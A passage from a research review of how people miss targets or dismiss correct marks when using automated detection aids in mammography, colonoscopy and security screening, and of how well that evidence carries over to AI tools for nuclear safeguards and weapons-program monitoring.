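The summary by Gastelum and colleagues does not give the target prevalence for the cooling-tower task. Yeh's experiments made one kind of target less expected than the rest. This is closer to a search for rare targets than the letter task is, but participants still found other targets throughout.

In the letter task, the rare events were the aid's mistakes. With the 95% aid, people were each shown 48 images without a box, and two of these (about 4%) contained a target. In screening with 5 targets per 1,000 cases, an aid that marked 90% of targets and 5% of harmless cases would leave a target in only about 0.05% of the unmarked cases. If people miss half of the unmarked targets when 8% of the images without a box contain one, they would probably miss more at 0.05%, but the experiments cannot show how many more.

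Sandia has also studied rare targets, though without an AI aid. In *Characterizing Human Performance*, Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021) showed people 1,000 images over about two hours. Depending on the group, a T appeared in 500, 100 or 10 of the images, or only in the last one. Detection followed the expected pattern overall, but performance on the final image did not. Speed and colleagues could not calculate d′ or the criterion for the single-target group, because each person had only one chance to find the target.

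Their second experiment was closer to real security work. People watched videos of whatever had set off an alarm on the perimeter of an imaginary facility, usually a bird, another animal or the weather. The share of alarms caused by attacks varied from 50% to 0.1%. The researchers had hoped to recruit security professionals but could test only 12 members of Sandia's general staff, and the attacks were too easy to spot. Participants still seemed less willing to report a threat when attacks were rare.

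The Sandia team's main advice to developers is to accept more false marks in exchange for fewer missed targets, but whether this works also depends on prevalence. It makes sense in the letter task, where people can reject a false mark at a glance and most marks are correct. The 80% aid in the second experiment correctly boxed 78% of the Ts and falsely boxed 17% of the images without one. If only one image in 1,000 contained a T, the same aid would produce more than 200 false marks for each correct one. Gastelum and colleagues recognize that too many false marks can make people ignore the aid, but they expect senior analysts and other colleagues to help dismiss any false marks that an analyst passes on. This review does not recover a correct mark that the first analyst has already dismissed along with the false ones.

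## Which ways of presenting an aid reduce missed targets?

The Sandia researchers varied the instructions people received, but designers can also change the aid itself. They can choose when its marks appear, whether people must request them, how they are worded and how suspicious something must look to be marked. A useful change has to keep people searching where the aid has marked nothing, without making them dismiss its correct marks. Several remedies researchers have tried do better on one of these counts and worse on the other.

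### An unaided look first

Marks that appear with the image draw the eye before a person has searched it. If they appear only after the person has given an answer, they cannot steer the first search. American regulators required radiologists to use older CAD this way.

In 2022 Melina Kunar of the University of Warwick compared the two arrangements. Her earlier experiments had shown how often people miss cancers that have no box around them. This time, under each arrangement, 20 volunteers with no medical training judged 1,000 mammograms, of which 100 contained a cancer. A red box surrounded the cancer in 60 of these and marked the wrong place in 20, and the other 20 had no box. A quarter of the normal mammograms also had a box.

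The volunteers missed 29% of cancers when the boxes appeared immediately and 21% when they appeared only after a first answer. False alarms did not differ significantly. The improvement came from images with the box in the wrong place. The delay made no significant difference for cancers without a box, but it raised misses from 6% to 11% for correctly boxed cancers, perhaps because people were reluctant to change their first answer.

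Even the gain on wrongly boxed cancers may not mean that more volunteers found the cancer. They spent only about half a second on the second look, so they probably did not search again. Kunar suspects that some who had overlooked the cancer saw a box, assumed the software had found something and changed their answer. They did not have to point to the cancer, so "present" counted as a hit even if they were looking at the wrong spot.

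A delay also helps less as the aid improves. By these figures, it reduces misses only if the software correctly marks fewer than about 75–85% of cancers, depending on how the reported averages weight the three kinds of image. With an aid that marks 90%, a delay would cause more misses among the correctly marked cancers than it would prevent among the others.

Results with professionals are no more encouraging. Older CAD brought no clear gain in detection even though radiologists were supposed to look first, and in the Milan experiment, making a first judgment gave little protection against wrong advice. In an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow's team, readers covered less of the image on a first look before CAD than when they worked without it, which supports the conjecture that readers relax when they expect help.

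*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European guide, cites several studies of chest scans in which reading was faster when the aid's marks appeared from the start than when readers first looked without them. Performance was only minimally poorer. Busy departments therefore have a reason to skip the unaided look.

### Does the unaided look survive in routine work?

Nobody seems to have measured how often readers in routine work follow a rule to look at the image before the software's result. The German PRAIM study did not impose such a rule. Its worklist displayed the software's "normal" tag before the radiologist opened the examination, and the AI viewer had a separate tab for reading examinations tagged normal quickly, one after another.

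Eisemann and colleagues learned in feedback sessions that radiologists who used the AI viewer only for examinations tagged normal did so largely for convenience. At the meetings where readers discuss suspicious cases, annotations displayed properly only if all readers had used the same viewer. A reader's first look is still aided if the worklist has already shown the software's classification, even when the marks are hidden until afterward. The same is true in any program that sorts examinations by risk score and lets readers see the score.

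PRAIM also provides the best field evidence for showing a mark late. Its alerts appeared only after a reader had judged an examination normal, and they led radiologists to 204 cancers. Radiologists saw no alert when they agreed with the software, so they had few false ones to dismiss. The study did not compare these alerts with the same marks shown from the start, so it does not show how much the timing contributed.

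### Marks that stay hidden until the reader asks

An ordinary display marks all the software's findings at once, which implies that the unmarked areas are harmless. Dutch researchers built a workstation that shows a finding only when the reader clicks on its location. If the software has found something there, an outline appears with a score for how suspicious it is. The rest of the image stays blank whether or not the software has found anything, so the lack of a mark in an area the reader hasn't clicked on is no evidence that the area is safe and no reason to stop searching.

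The system cannot prevent oversights, because readers do not click on cancers they have not noticed. Its designers accepted this because they believed that radiologists miss many cancers by misjudging them. The design protects against ending the search early, but a click that brings up nothing could persuade a reader to dismiss a real cancer.

*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* reports a test with four radiologists and five other trained readers. They read 120 cases, including 40 with a cancer that the original screening had missed, both with and without the system. The table gives the average share of cancers they located correctly at false-positive rates of up to 10%.

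| | No aid | Marks on request | Reader's and software's scores averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Other readers | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The overall gain from marks on request was statistically significant, and average reading time rose by only about a second, to 86 seconds. But most of the gain came from readers who were not radiologists, and one of the four radiologists did worse with the system.

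For the last column, the researchers computed a weighted average of the reader's score and the software's for each finding the reader had reported unaided. This improved the results of all nine readers. The four radiologists did better with this average than when they saw the software's score and weighed it themselves, although four people are too few to settle the matter. The researchers expected clinics to resist a verdict calculated by formula, so they built the interactive system.

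Hiding the marks kept readers from seeing about half of the 546 false ones. It also kept the average reader from seeing five of the 41 correct marks, which an ordinary display would have shown. All five were on cancers that the reader failed to report.

A larger experiment compared marks hidden until requested with ordinary ones. In *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013) had nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 examinations twice, once with each kind of display. They measured the area under the part of the ROC curve with false-positive rates of up to 20%, counting only cancers that readers located correctly. This area increased by a statistically significant amount, from 0.57 without an aid to 0.62 with marks on request, but did not change with ordinary marks.

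This is the best result any of these displays has produced with experts, but the two displays differed in content as well as in who controlled them. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, the ordinary marks were outlines without scores, while the hidden ones had scores. Readers paid more attention when the score differed from their own view, so the scores may account for some of the gain.

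People may also not ask for help that is available only on request. In another experiment from 2022, Kunar let volunteers choose, after giving a first answer, whether to see the software's boxes. The volunteers asked for the boxes on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes always appeared immediately, but they also raised fewer false alarms (17% instead of 30%). They may have had little interest in the task, since Kunar discarded 14% of the responses, nearly all because they were impossibly fast. Radiologists have more reason to ask, although AuntMinnieEurope reports that most of those in the Dutch experiment queried only a limited number of places.

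### Warning people about the aid

In a 2023 study by Kunar and Watson, volunteers who read that an incorrect box from the aid was likely to make them miss a cancer performed about as well as those who read that the aid's boxes greatly helped people to find cancers. The study tested whether such a warning would make people search more by reducing their trust in the aid. There were 20 volunteers in each group, and half of the images contained a cancer.

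A second experiment gave blunter instructions. One group read that the boxes were often wrong and to ignore them, while the other read that the boxes were accurate and to use them. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms on normal images with a box. It found correctly boxed cancers just as often, apparently because a bright red box is hard to ignore even when people are told to. The warning did not help people find cancers when there was no box.

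When Kunar and Watson repeated the experiment at 10% prevalence, the warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. This result is more relevant to screening than the original one. In the Sandia experiments, telling people to watch for unmarked targets also did not significantly help.

Even the favorable results are hard to interpret because the comparison group was encouraged to use the boxes. The difference may show that the warning helped, that the encouragement did harm, or both. A hospital is also unlikely to pay for an aid and then tell its readers to ignore it. A milder warning would be more realistic, but the one tested had no effect.

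### What the message says and when it appears

An aid can display a verdict on the whole image instead of marking a location. Its designer must choose whether the wording is definite or hedged, and whether the aid comments on every image or only on suspicious ones. In 2024 Patterson and Kunar tested the four combinations with 152 students, each of whom used one version to judge 300 mammograms, 30 of them with a cancer. The aid gave a positive message for 20 of the cancers and for 90 of the 270 normal images.

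| | Message only on suspicious images | Message on every image |
|---|---|---|
| Definite | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent" |
| Hedged | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Likely" or "Cancer Not Likely" |

Students missed the fewest cancers when the aid marked suspicious images "Cancer Present" and showed nothing on the rest. They missed more when every image had a message, probably because an explicit "absent" reassures people more than a blank space does. False alarms did not differ significantly between the four versions.

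The effect of hedging is harder to judge. Patterson and Kunar measured over-reliance as the gap between the miss rates for cancers with and without a positive message, and hedged wording narrowed this gap. But the gap also narrows if people pay less attention to correct messages, which does not help them find cancer. Students who saw "Cancer Likely" only on suspicious images missed more of the cancers with that message than of those without one. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this result. They recommend the definite version for clinical testing because it led to the fewest misses.

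Definite wording would also mislead readers. In this experiment, "Cancer Present" was correct for 20 of 110 images (18%). In a screening program with 5 cancers per 1,000 women, an aid with the same hit and false-alarm rates would be correct about 1% of the time. Readers who saw that message all day would soon stop believing it. The students judged only 300 images and got no feedback during the main task, so they had little chance to learn how often the message was wrong.

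A mark's appearance can matter as well as its wording. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, readers were more likely to recall a healthy woman when the software's mark was larger. They were also more likely to recall a woman with cancer when the mark on a mass was larger, but mark size made no such difference for calcium specks. Larger marks may have surrounded more conspicuous shadows, so the study does not prove that size itself influenced the readers.

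### How many false marks are worth accepting?

None of these displays reliably helped people find cancers that the software had left unmarked. A more direct solution is to lower the threshold of suspicion at which the software adds a mark, which leaves fewer cancers unmarked but produces more false marks. The invented example below shows this tradeoff for an aid with a d′ of 2.5 and 10,000 cases, 50 of which contain a target.

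| Harmless cases marked | Targets marked | Targets unmarked | False marks per correct mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | 22 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 40 | 10 | 12 |
| 20% | 48 | 2 | 42 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 | 100 |

Suppose people act on 90% of correct marks and find 40% of unmarked targets. Moving from the second row to the third would then raise the number of targets found from 40 to 44, but this gain would disappear if the extra false marks made people act on less than about 82% of correct marks. Moving from the third row to the fourth would mark another 3,000 harmless cases, and a fall from 90% to below 88% would cancel the benefit.

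The case for a lower threshold is therefore strongest when the aid leaves many targets unmarked, people seldom find those targets themselves, and false marks are quick to check. In Taib's study, readers coped better with the AI's false marks than with its misses. AuntMinnie concludes from this that hospitals should choose thresholds that minimize such misses.

Experiments have found no single point at which people stop heeding marks. Airport screeners heeded fewer alarms when a smaller share were correct, and the Texas radiologists dismissed nearly all of older CAD's marks. In Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012), *Clinically missed cancer*, radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of the software's prompts. But the German radiologists changed their judgment after almost half of the alerts, though few alerts led to a cancer being found. Those alerts were rare, and each concerned a specific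 disagreement. So people's responses may depend on how often marks interrupt their work as well as how often the marks are right.

An airport can avoid the problem by searching every flagged bag, so that screeners no longer decide which alarms to accept. Elsewhere, whoever sets the threshold needs to measure how people respond at that setting, because the aid's ROC curve does not show this. The measurement also goes out of date when an update to the software or the mammography machine changes how the aid performs.

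### Which remedies have experts tried?

| Remedy | People | Cases with a target | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided look before marks | Volunteers | 10% | Laboratory |
| Unaided judgment before advice | Breast radiologists | 50% | Laboratory |
| Alert only after a "normal" judgment | Radiologists | Under 1% | Routine screening |
| Marks on request | Radiologists and other trained readers | 33–40% | Laboratory |
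| Strong warning | Volunteers | 10% and 50% | Laboratory |
| Wording and frequency of messages | Students | 10% | Laboratory |
| Different thresholds | Airport screeners | About 8–9% | Simulated screening |

Only the German alerts have been studied with professionals in routine work at a realistic prevalence, and those radiologists chose when to use the system. Marks shown on request have the best results with experts, but those results come from test sets in which at least a third of the cases contained cancer. In Kunar's 2017 experiment, the harm from a missing box was large at 2% prevalence and barely detectable at 50%. Tests with many cancers may therefore understate the benefit of a display that stops blank areas from reassuring readers. They may also understate its drawbacks, because readers who rarely see a cancer may query fewer places.

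### Does long use of an aid erode unaided skill?

Having people search without the aid also assumes that they can still search well on their own. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera while software marks possible polyps on the screen. Doctors are judged partly by how often they find an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study led by Krzysztof Budzyń at four Polish centers. After the centers introduced AI in late 2021, doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided procedures from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each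 done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the drop.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The doctors may instead have searched less actively because they had become used to help, or the patients may have differed. The later group included a larger share of men, though that should have raised detection. The researchers adjusted for several differences between the groups, but Zhou points out that they did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change.

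In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors before they had the aid, while they used it and after it was taken away. They counted the procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With the aid | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
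| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the increase among inexperienced doctors while they had the aid. Once they no longer had it, their adjusted odds of finding a polyp were 1.03 times those at the start (95% interval 0.79 to 1.34), so there was no clear sign that they had lost skill or learned from the software. For experienced doctors the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), which is compatible with a modest loss of skill.

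The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors used the aid on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the aid. That would not help a service that uses AI every day and expects its doctors to catch what the software misses.

Other evidence suggests that aids do no lasting harm. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura's team in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees taught with an aid later scored better on quality measures, but the study included only six doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting any loss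 may be.

Polyps are also far more common than cancers in breast screening or bombs in bags, and comparable before-and-after measurements of mammography readers are hard to find. Any decline in unaided skill would affect trial results as well as practice. Budzyń's team raises the possibility that some of the apparent benefit of AI in colonoscopy trials arose because doctors used to the aid did worse in the unaided group.

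## How far does the evidence apply to detecting weapons programs?

Inspectors and analysts who look for weapons programs already use detection aids, mostly to monitor nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use this material only for declared, peaceful purposes. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Studies of what its staff notice and miss when they use an aid are hard to find, so this section relies largely on evidence from mammography and security screening.

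### Where analysts use aids

Nuclear inspectors review footage from cameras that record activity at a site between inspections. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes software that recognizes when operators of Canadian-designed CANDU reactors move casks of used fuel from cooling ponds to dry storage. The software flags each movement in the review program, and an inspector decides what it means. In the developers' tests, it was far more accurate than the motion detector that inspectors normally use.

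Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, is introducing a similar tool. It can cut the events needing manual review over six months from 700 to 11, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The Centre, which developed the tool, says it still detects everything that matters, but gives no miss rate. Inspectors train a separate model for each camera and area of interest because no ready-made models existed for the relevant objects, which also vary between sites, according to *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026).

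The main technique for satellite images is change detection, in which software compares two images of the same place and picks out differences such as new buildings or mining. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) describes how analysts can check these changes against what the country has declared. Software that recognizes whole facilities is less advanced. Elliott, Shields and colleagues (2022) began with known American nuclear power plants, which are large and easy to define. According to Stanford HAI, there is no automatic way to tell whether a site is making nuclear weapons, because the visual signs are subtle, vary from site to site and are often deliberately obscured.

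The IAEA also collects news, scientific papers and other public information every day, and has tested software that ranks new documents by relevance. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the agency's summary of a 2025 workshop, concludes that AI already helps staff prioritize this material and review footage, but cannot recommend conclusions about a country.

Direct evidence on chemical and biological weapons programs is thin. Most of it consists of proposals, and none of the work described here measures how an aid changes what a person finds. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by science advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, suggests using AI to find anomalies in countries' declarations and to analyze satellite images when preparing inspections. It also warns that automated laboratories could change the traditional indicators of a weapons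 program. For biological weapons, NTI (2022) published a proposal to use machine learning to look for unusual purchases. An American defense project described in DVIDS's *Finding Data in the Drift* aims to estimate amounts of hazardous material from images, but it deals with chemical weapons used on a battlefield, not the search for a program.

### How the conditions differ

The screening studies support two main findings about behavior. People dismiss many correct marks when most marks are false, and they often miss targets that an aid leaves unmarked. The studies also measured people's accuracy with and without particular aids. Differences between screening and weapons monitoring affect these results in different ways.

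| Condition | In weapons monitoring | Effect on the screening findings |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Unknown, probably far below the 0.5% of breast screening | Strengthens both findings about behavior |
| Visual definition of the target | From a standard container to an ordinary-looking laboratory | Weakens the finding that false marks are easy to reject |
| Known outcomes | Few, especially for misses | Weakens the accuracy figures |
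| Feedback | Little, and mostly about flagged material | Leaves the size of the effects open |
| Time per case | Seconds when sorting, possibly weeks for a suspicious site | Weakens the findings for close study only |
| Independent reviewers | Several for flagged material, perhaps none for the rest | Weakens the findings on false marks only |
| Opponent | Tries to look ordinary | Weakens the accuracy figures and adds to the concern about unmarked targets |

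When targets are rarer, people have more reason to dismiss an aid's marks and to trust unmarked images. But few experiments have tested target rates below 0.1%, so the size of these effects at lower rates is a guess.

Prevalence also depends on what counts as a target. Operators regularly move casks of used fuel and declare the movements, so an inspector who reviews flagged footage sees many of them. The rare target is an undeclared movement, which may look exactly like a declared one.

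An inspector can recognize a cask at a glance, so false marks on other objects should do little harm. When they could not tell what a marked object was, people have made both kinds of error. Novices accepted false marks that labeled smokestacks as cooling towers, while airport screeners dismissed correct alarms on bare explosives. The screeners knew that most alarms were false, so analysts who see thousands of false marks will probably dismiss correct ones too.

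Inspectors also have to notice things that nobody told them to look for. In *Don't Believe Your Eyes*, Gastelum, Matzen and Stites (2019) had people find their way around a building and later tested their memory for objects along the route. People recognized about 98% of the objects they had been told to find, but only about half of the others. This was a test of memory, and without knowing how often people falsely recognized objects, we can't tell whether one half is much better than guessing. Still, the result is consistent with the military experiments in which cues made people overlook an unexpected target.

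In breast screening, biopsies confirm most of the cancers that readers find, and interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, reveal many of those they miss. A missed weapons program may be discovered decades later or never. Anderson, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation*, write that sparse data and rare events make a representative test set "difficult or impossible" to assemble. An analyst therefore cannot know an aid's miss rate as well as a radiologist can, and has less basis for deciding how far to trust the aid when it leaves an image unmarked.

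The lack of feedback has two opposing effects. People seem to become more reluctant to report rare targets when they get feedback after every answer, so analysts may show a smaller prevalence effect than laboratory volunteers. But students also learned from feedback to stop relying on an aid's "no threat" cues. Analysts seldom get such feedback, so they may keep relying on those cues. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger in analysts' work.

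An analyst who already suspects a site can return to it many times, order new images and consult colleagues, so pressing the wrong button or deciding too quickly should matter much less than in baggage screening. The first sorting of images, such as the quick review of candidate missile sites in the Missouri study, is closer to screening.

Extra reviewers help mainly with flagged material, which Gastelum and colleagues expect analysts to pass to someone more senior. An image that neither the aid nor the first analyst flags may never reach anyone else. In double reading of mammograms, by contrast, the second reader also sees the cases that the first one cleared. A second opinion also adds little if the reviewer tends to miss what the aid misses, which is likely when both have learned from the same few historical cases.

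A government with a secret weapons program has reason to make its sites look ordinary, whereas cancers do not adapt to detection software. An aid may therefore do worse on new programs than on the known ones in its test set. Parada and colleagues also warn that states could forge satellite images to hide their own activities or implicate another country. An aid could mark something in a forged image that looks convincing however long the analyst studies it.

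### When the equipment has a legitimate use

Dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and military uses, limits the comparison most. A biopsy usually shows whether a suspicious spot is cancer, and a hand search shows whether a bag contains a bomb, but identifying a piece of equipment does not show what its owner is doing with it.

The problem is worst for biological weapons. Fermenters make medicines, dairy products, alcoholic drinks and biofuels, but they can also produce biological agents. Smithson writes in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that bioweapons sites have few distinctive external features, and that peaceful and military work are almost as hard to tell apart from inside the building. In the Soviet program, many facilities also made civilian products, which masked their military purpose.

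Suppose 1,000 sites have large fermenters and one of them belongs to a weapons program. An aid that marks all 1,000 sites and nothing else finds fermenters perfectly, but its PPV for weapons programs is 0.1%. Researchers who scored only whether people found the equipment would not measure the harder part of the task, which is judging whether the equipment belongs to a weapons program.

Findings about how people use marks should transfer better than findings about accuracy. Whether a mark draws attention, how many false marks people tolerate and what they infer from an unmarked area depend largely on the searcher and the display. A 29% gain in cancers found depends on the cancers, the mammograms and the particular AI system, so it can't be used to estimate the gain in another task.

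An aid could also rate a whole site as suspicious, not just mark equipment. The closest comparison is with the radiologists who often followed a wrong category suggested for a mammogram. Analysts might be less likely to follow a wrong rating because they can consult other sources, but looking at the same image again would help them even less than it helped the radiologists.

An inspection on the ground is the closest equivalent to a biopsy. After the 1990–91 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors exposed a biological weapons program that Iraq had hidden among civilian facilities. Airport staff can search every flagged bag, but weapons inspectors need access and time and cannot visit every place that software marks, so analysts have to dismiss most marks from a distance.

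### Ten targets in 100,000 images

An invented example shows how the rarity of targets affects the work. Among 100,000 images, 10 show a target, and an aid marks 90% of those 10 and 5% of the other images.

| | Target | No target | Total | Share with a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 9 | 5,000 | 5,009 | 0.18% |
| Unmarked | 1 | 94,990 | 94,991 | 0.001% |
| All | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 | 0.01% |

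Only about one mark in 557 is correct. In breast screening, with 5 cancers per 1,000 women, about 8% of the same aid's marks would be correct.

The aid is still useful, because the 5% of images it marks contain nine of the ten targets. At a minute per image, an analyst could review the marked images in 83 hours. Reviewing the unmarked images would take nearly 1,600 hours to find the one remaining target.

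On these figures, how analysts treat the marked images matters more than whether they check the unmarked ones. They would lose four or five targets if they dismissed half of the correct marks, as airport screeners did with bare explosives, but only one if they never looked at an unmarked image. Lowering the aid's threshold until it marked 20% of the harmless images would add about 15,000 false marks and catch at most one more target.

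This reasoning assumes that the aid really marks 90% of targets. Suppose that the developers had 10 known cases to test it on and that it marked nine. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity, *p*, runs between two limits. At the lower limit, the chance of marking nine or more of the ten is only 2.5%:

10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* = 0.555

At the upper limit, the chance of marking nine or fewer is only 2.5%:

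1 − *p*¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* = 0.997

The test is therefore compatible with any sensitivity from about 55% to nearly 100%. At 55%, four or five of the ten targets would be among the unmarked images, and ignoring those images would lose as many targets as dismissing half of the correct marks did in the first calculation.

Even this wide interval is too optimistic, because it is valid only if the 10 cases are a random sample of all targets. Known weapons programs were probably easier to detect than those that remain hidden. Developers who keep adjusting an aid and testing it on the same cases also inflate its apparent performance, as Anderson and colleagues point out.

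*Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues) reports that the IAEA's safeguards department has said it has zero tolerance for missed targets in some uses of machine learning. No test can confirm that an aid never misses. To show with 95% confidence that an aid catches more than 99% of targets, developers would need to test it on 299 known cases without a single miss. They might find 299 declared cask movements on video, but they would not find 299 secret weapons sites.

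### How strong is the case for transfer?

The argument for applying the screening evidence to weapons detection is that the same behavior appears in both volunteers and professionals, and with several kinds of image. An analyst sorting satellite images with the help of marks is also looking for something rare, and nothing about the subject of the images obviously protects against the same errors. Several differences should make the errors worse, because targets are rarer, fewer outcomes are known, and an opponent is hiding the targets. On this view, the losses in weapons detection are likely to be at least as large as those seen in screening.

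One argument against applying this evidence to weapons programs is that, without an aid, there would often be no search at all. A radiologist reads every mammogram whether or not the clinic has software, so the studies compared aided reading with unaided reading. Gastelum and colleagues at Sandia point out that nuclear safeguards involve too much potentially relevant data for people to review it all without algorithms. An aid that makes analysts less careful could still help them find far more targets by directing them to places they would never have examined.

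A conclusion about a country also doesn't depend on one image. The IAEA combines what the country declares, what IAEA inspectors find and information from elsewhere. Suppose a secret program leaves 10 traces and analysts have a 30% chance of noticing each. If the chances are independent, analysts have a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of noticing at least one. A 70% miss rate for each trace might therefore be tolerable here, though it would be disastrous in breast screening. Third parties alerted the IAEA to some of the undeclared nuclear activities it has investigated, so image search is not the only way to find them.

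The 97% figure makes the second argument look stronger than it is. If one aid sorts all the material, or one method of concealment hides several traces, analysts will tend to miss those traces together. In the extreme case, they would notice either all the traces or none, and the chance of noticing the program would fall back to 30%. Analysts must also recognize what a trace means after noticing it.

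The argument about unsearched material is stronger. It applies to open-source collections and satellite searches of large areas, but not to surveillance footage from nuclear sites, where inspectors have been reviewing the events that the new tool now filters out. The software there changes a search that people were already doing, as it does in mammography, so the screening findings about unmarked targets apply most directly to this footage.

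### Borrowing safeguards from screening

A monitoring agency could insert test targets into its analysts' work, as airports do with threat image projection. About 100 test targets would measure a team's hit rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. Adding them to the 100,000 images above would raise prevalence from 0.01% to 0.11%, which is still very low. The agency should leave some test targets unmarked, because otherwise it would learn only how analysts respond to correct marks.

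Realistic test cases are hard to make. Researchers at Sandia created 720,000 synthetic images of containers for uranium hexafluoride, a compound used in uranium enrichment. Gastelum, Shead and Marshall (2022) report in *But it Looks so Real!* that software trained on such images learned the wrong features and that backgrounds had an unexpectedly large effect. People might also learn to spot the artificial images instead of the containers. Real images of known sites, without labels, would avoid this problem, but few exist, and experienced analysts may recognize the places.

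A test case could also do harm if someone mistook it for evidence against a country. The system would have to identify it as a test as soon as the analyst responded. As at airports, someone would also have to examine every find that was not a test.

An unaided first look is less promising. In screening, it did little to stop people from missing targets the aid had not marked, and agencies adopt aids partly because they cannot look at everything unaided. It also comes too late if software has already chosen which images the analyst sees. It would be more practical for one analyst to assess a small random sample of the material without the aid while another assesses the same sample with it. Parada and colleagues suggest running AI in parallel with expert analysis as an independent assessment. The two assessments would not be independent if the expert saw the AI's result first.

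Reviewing a random sample of unmarked images is a poor way to find out what an aid misses when targets are extremely rare. In the example, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing the one unmarked target, and a sample of 10,000 has about an 11% chance. If there were five unmarked targets, the larger sample would probably contain none of them. Even if the sample included a target, the reviewer might overlook it.

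Finding no targets in the sample would not prove much either. If reviewers found none in 3,000 unmarked images and were certain to recognize any target, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one unmarked image in 1,000 contains a target. That limit would still allow about 95 targets among the unmarked images, although the whole collection contains only ten.

Sampling is better suited to surveillance footage. Inspectors could occasionally review all 700 events from a six-month period, including the 689 that the tool would have removed. They could also check whether the tool flagged every movement that the operator declared, since the declarations would provide many known cases with little extra work. Even if the tool flagged them all, it could still miss an undeclared movement, especially one that someone had tried to hide.

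For other material, an agency could choose the sample instead of drawing it at random, concentrating on images that scored just below the threshold or on cases where a second, different program disagreed with the first. *AI/ML Applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL* (Shoman, 2024) reports that Sandia has passed to the IAEA a video tool that learned only from normal behavior and flags departures from it. Shoman notes that software trained on known anomalies often performs poorly on new ones, so the two types may miss different things. However, a tool trained on normal behavior may flag harmless events and miss secret activity that looks normal.

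Agencies can also watch for changes in an aid's output, such as a sudden shift in its scores, which may mean that the images no longer resemble those it was trained on. This can reveal a decline in performance even when there are no known targets to test the aid on. Checking whether the aid's explanations look sensible is less reliable. Anderson and colleagues describe software for classifying spectrograms, which are pictures of a signal's frequencies over time. A general-purpose version highlighted the vertical stripes that experts expected it to use, but it was classifying the pictures as curtains.

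### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would need professional analysts, realistic images and enough hidden test targets to measure how often analysts miss them. Researchers could add the targets to the analysts' ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms in a hospital. Each analyst would work some periods with the aid and others without it, in random order. Each target would be shown to some analysts with the aid and to different analysts without it, so that differences in difficulty between targets could not explain the result.

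The study would mainly compare how often analysts using the aid find the targets it leaves unmarked with how often other analysts find the same targets without it. To detect a fall from 60% to 40% reliably, the researchers would need about 95 observations of these targets in each condition. If the aid left half of the test targets unmarked, each condition would need 190 targets. At a prevalence of 0.1%, analysts would have to judge 190,000 images in each condition, which would take about 3,200 hours at a minute per image. Forty analysts could complete each condition in two weeks. The true requirement would be somewhat larger, because each analyst would contribute several observations and some analysts would be better than others.

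Most agencies would not accept an aid that misses half of its targets, but testing one that misses a tenth would require five times as many images to produce the same number of misses. Alberdi and colleagues made a similar compromise with their mammograms. The researchers could later recalculate the overall result for a better aid, although people may behave differently when misses are rarer.

The experiment should also compare what analysts find with and without the aid in equal amounts of time, because the aid could let them cover far more material, which might outweigh any loss of care. It should include harmless sites that have the same equipment as the dangerous ones, and analysts should recommend whether to investigate each site further. Without the harmless sites, the experiment would test whether an aid helps analysts find equipment, but not whether it helps them recognize a weapons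 program.
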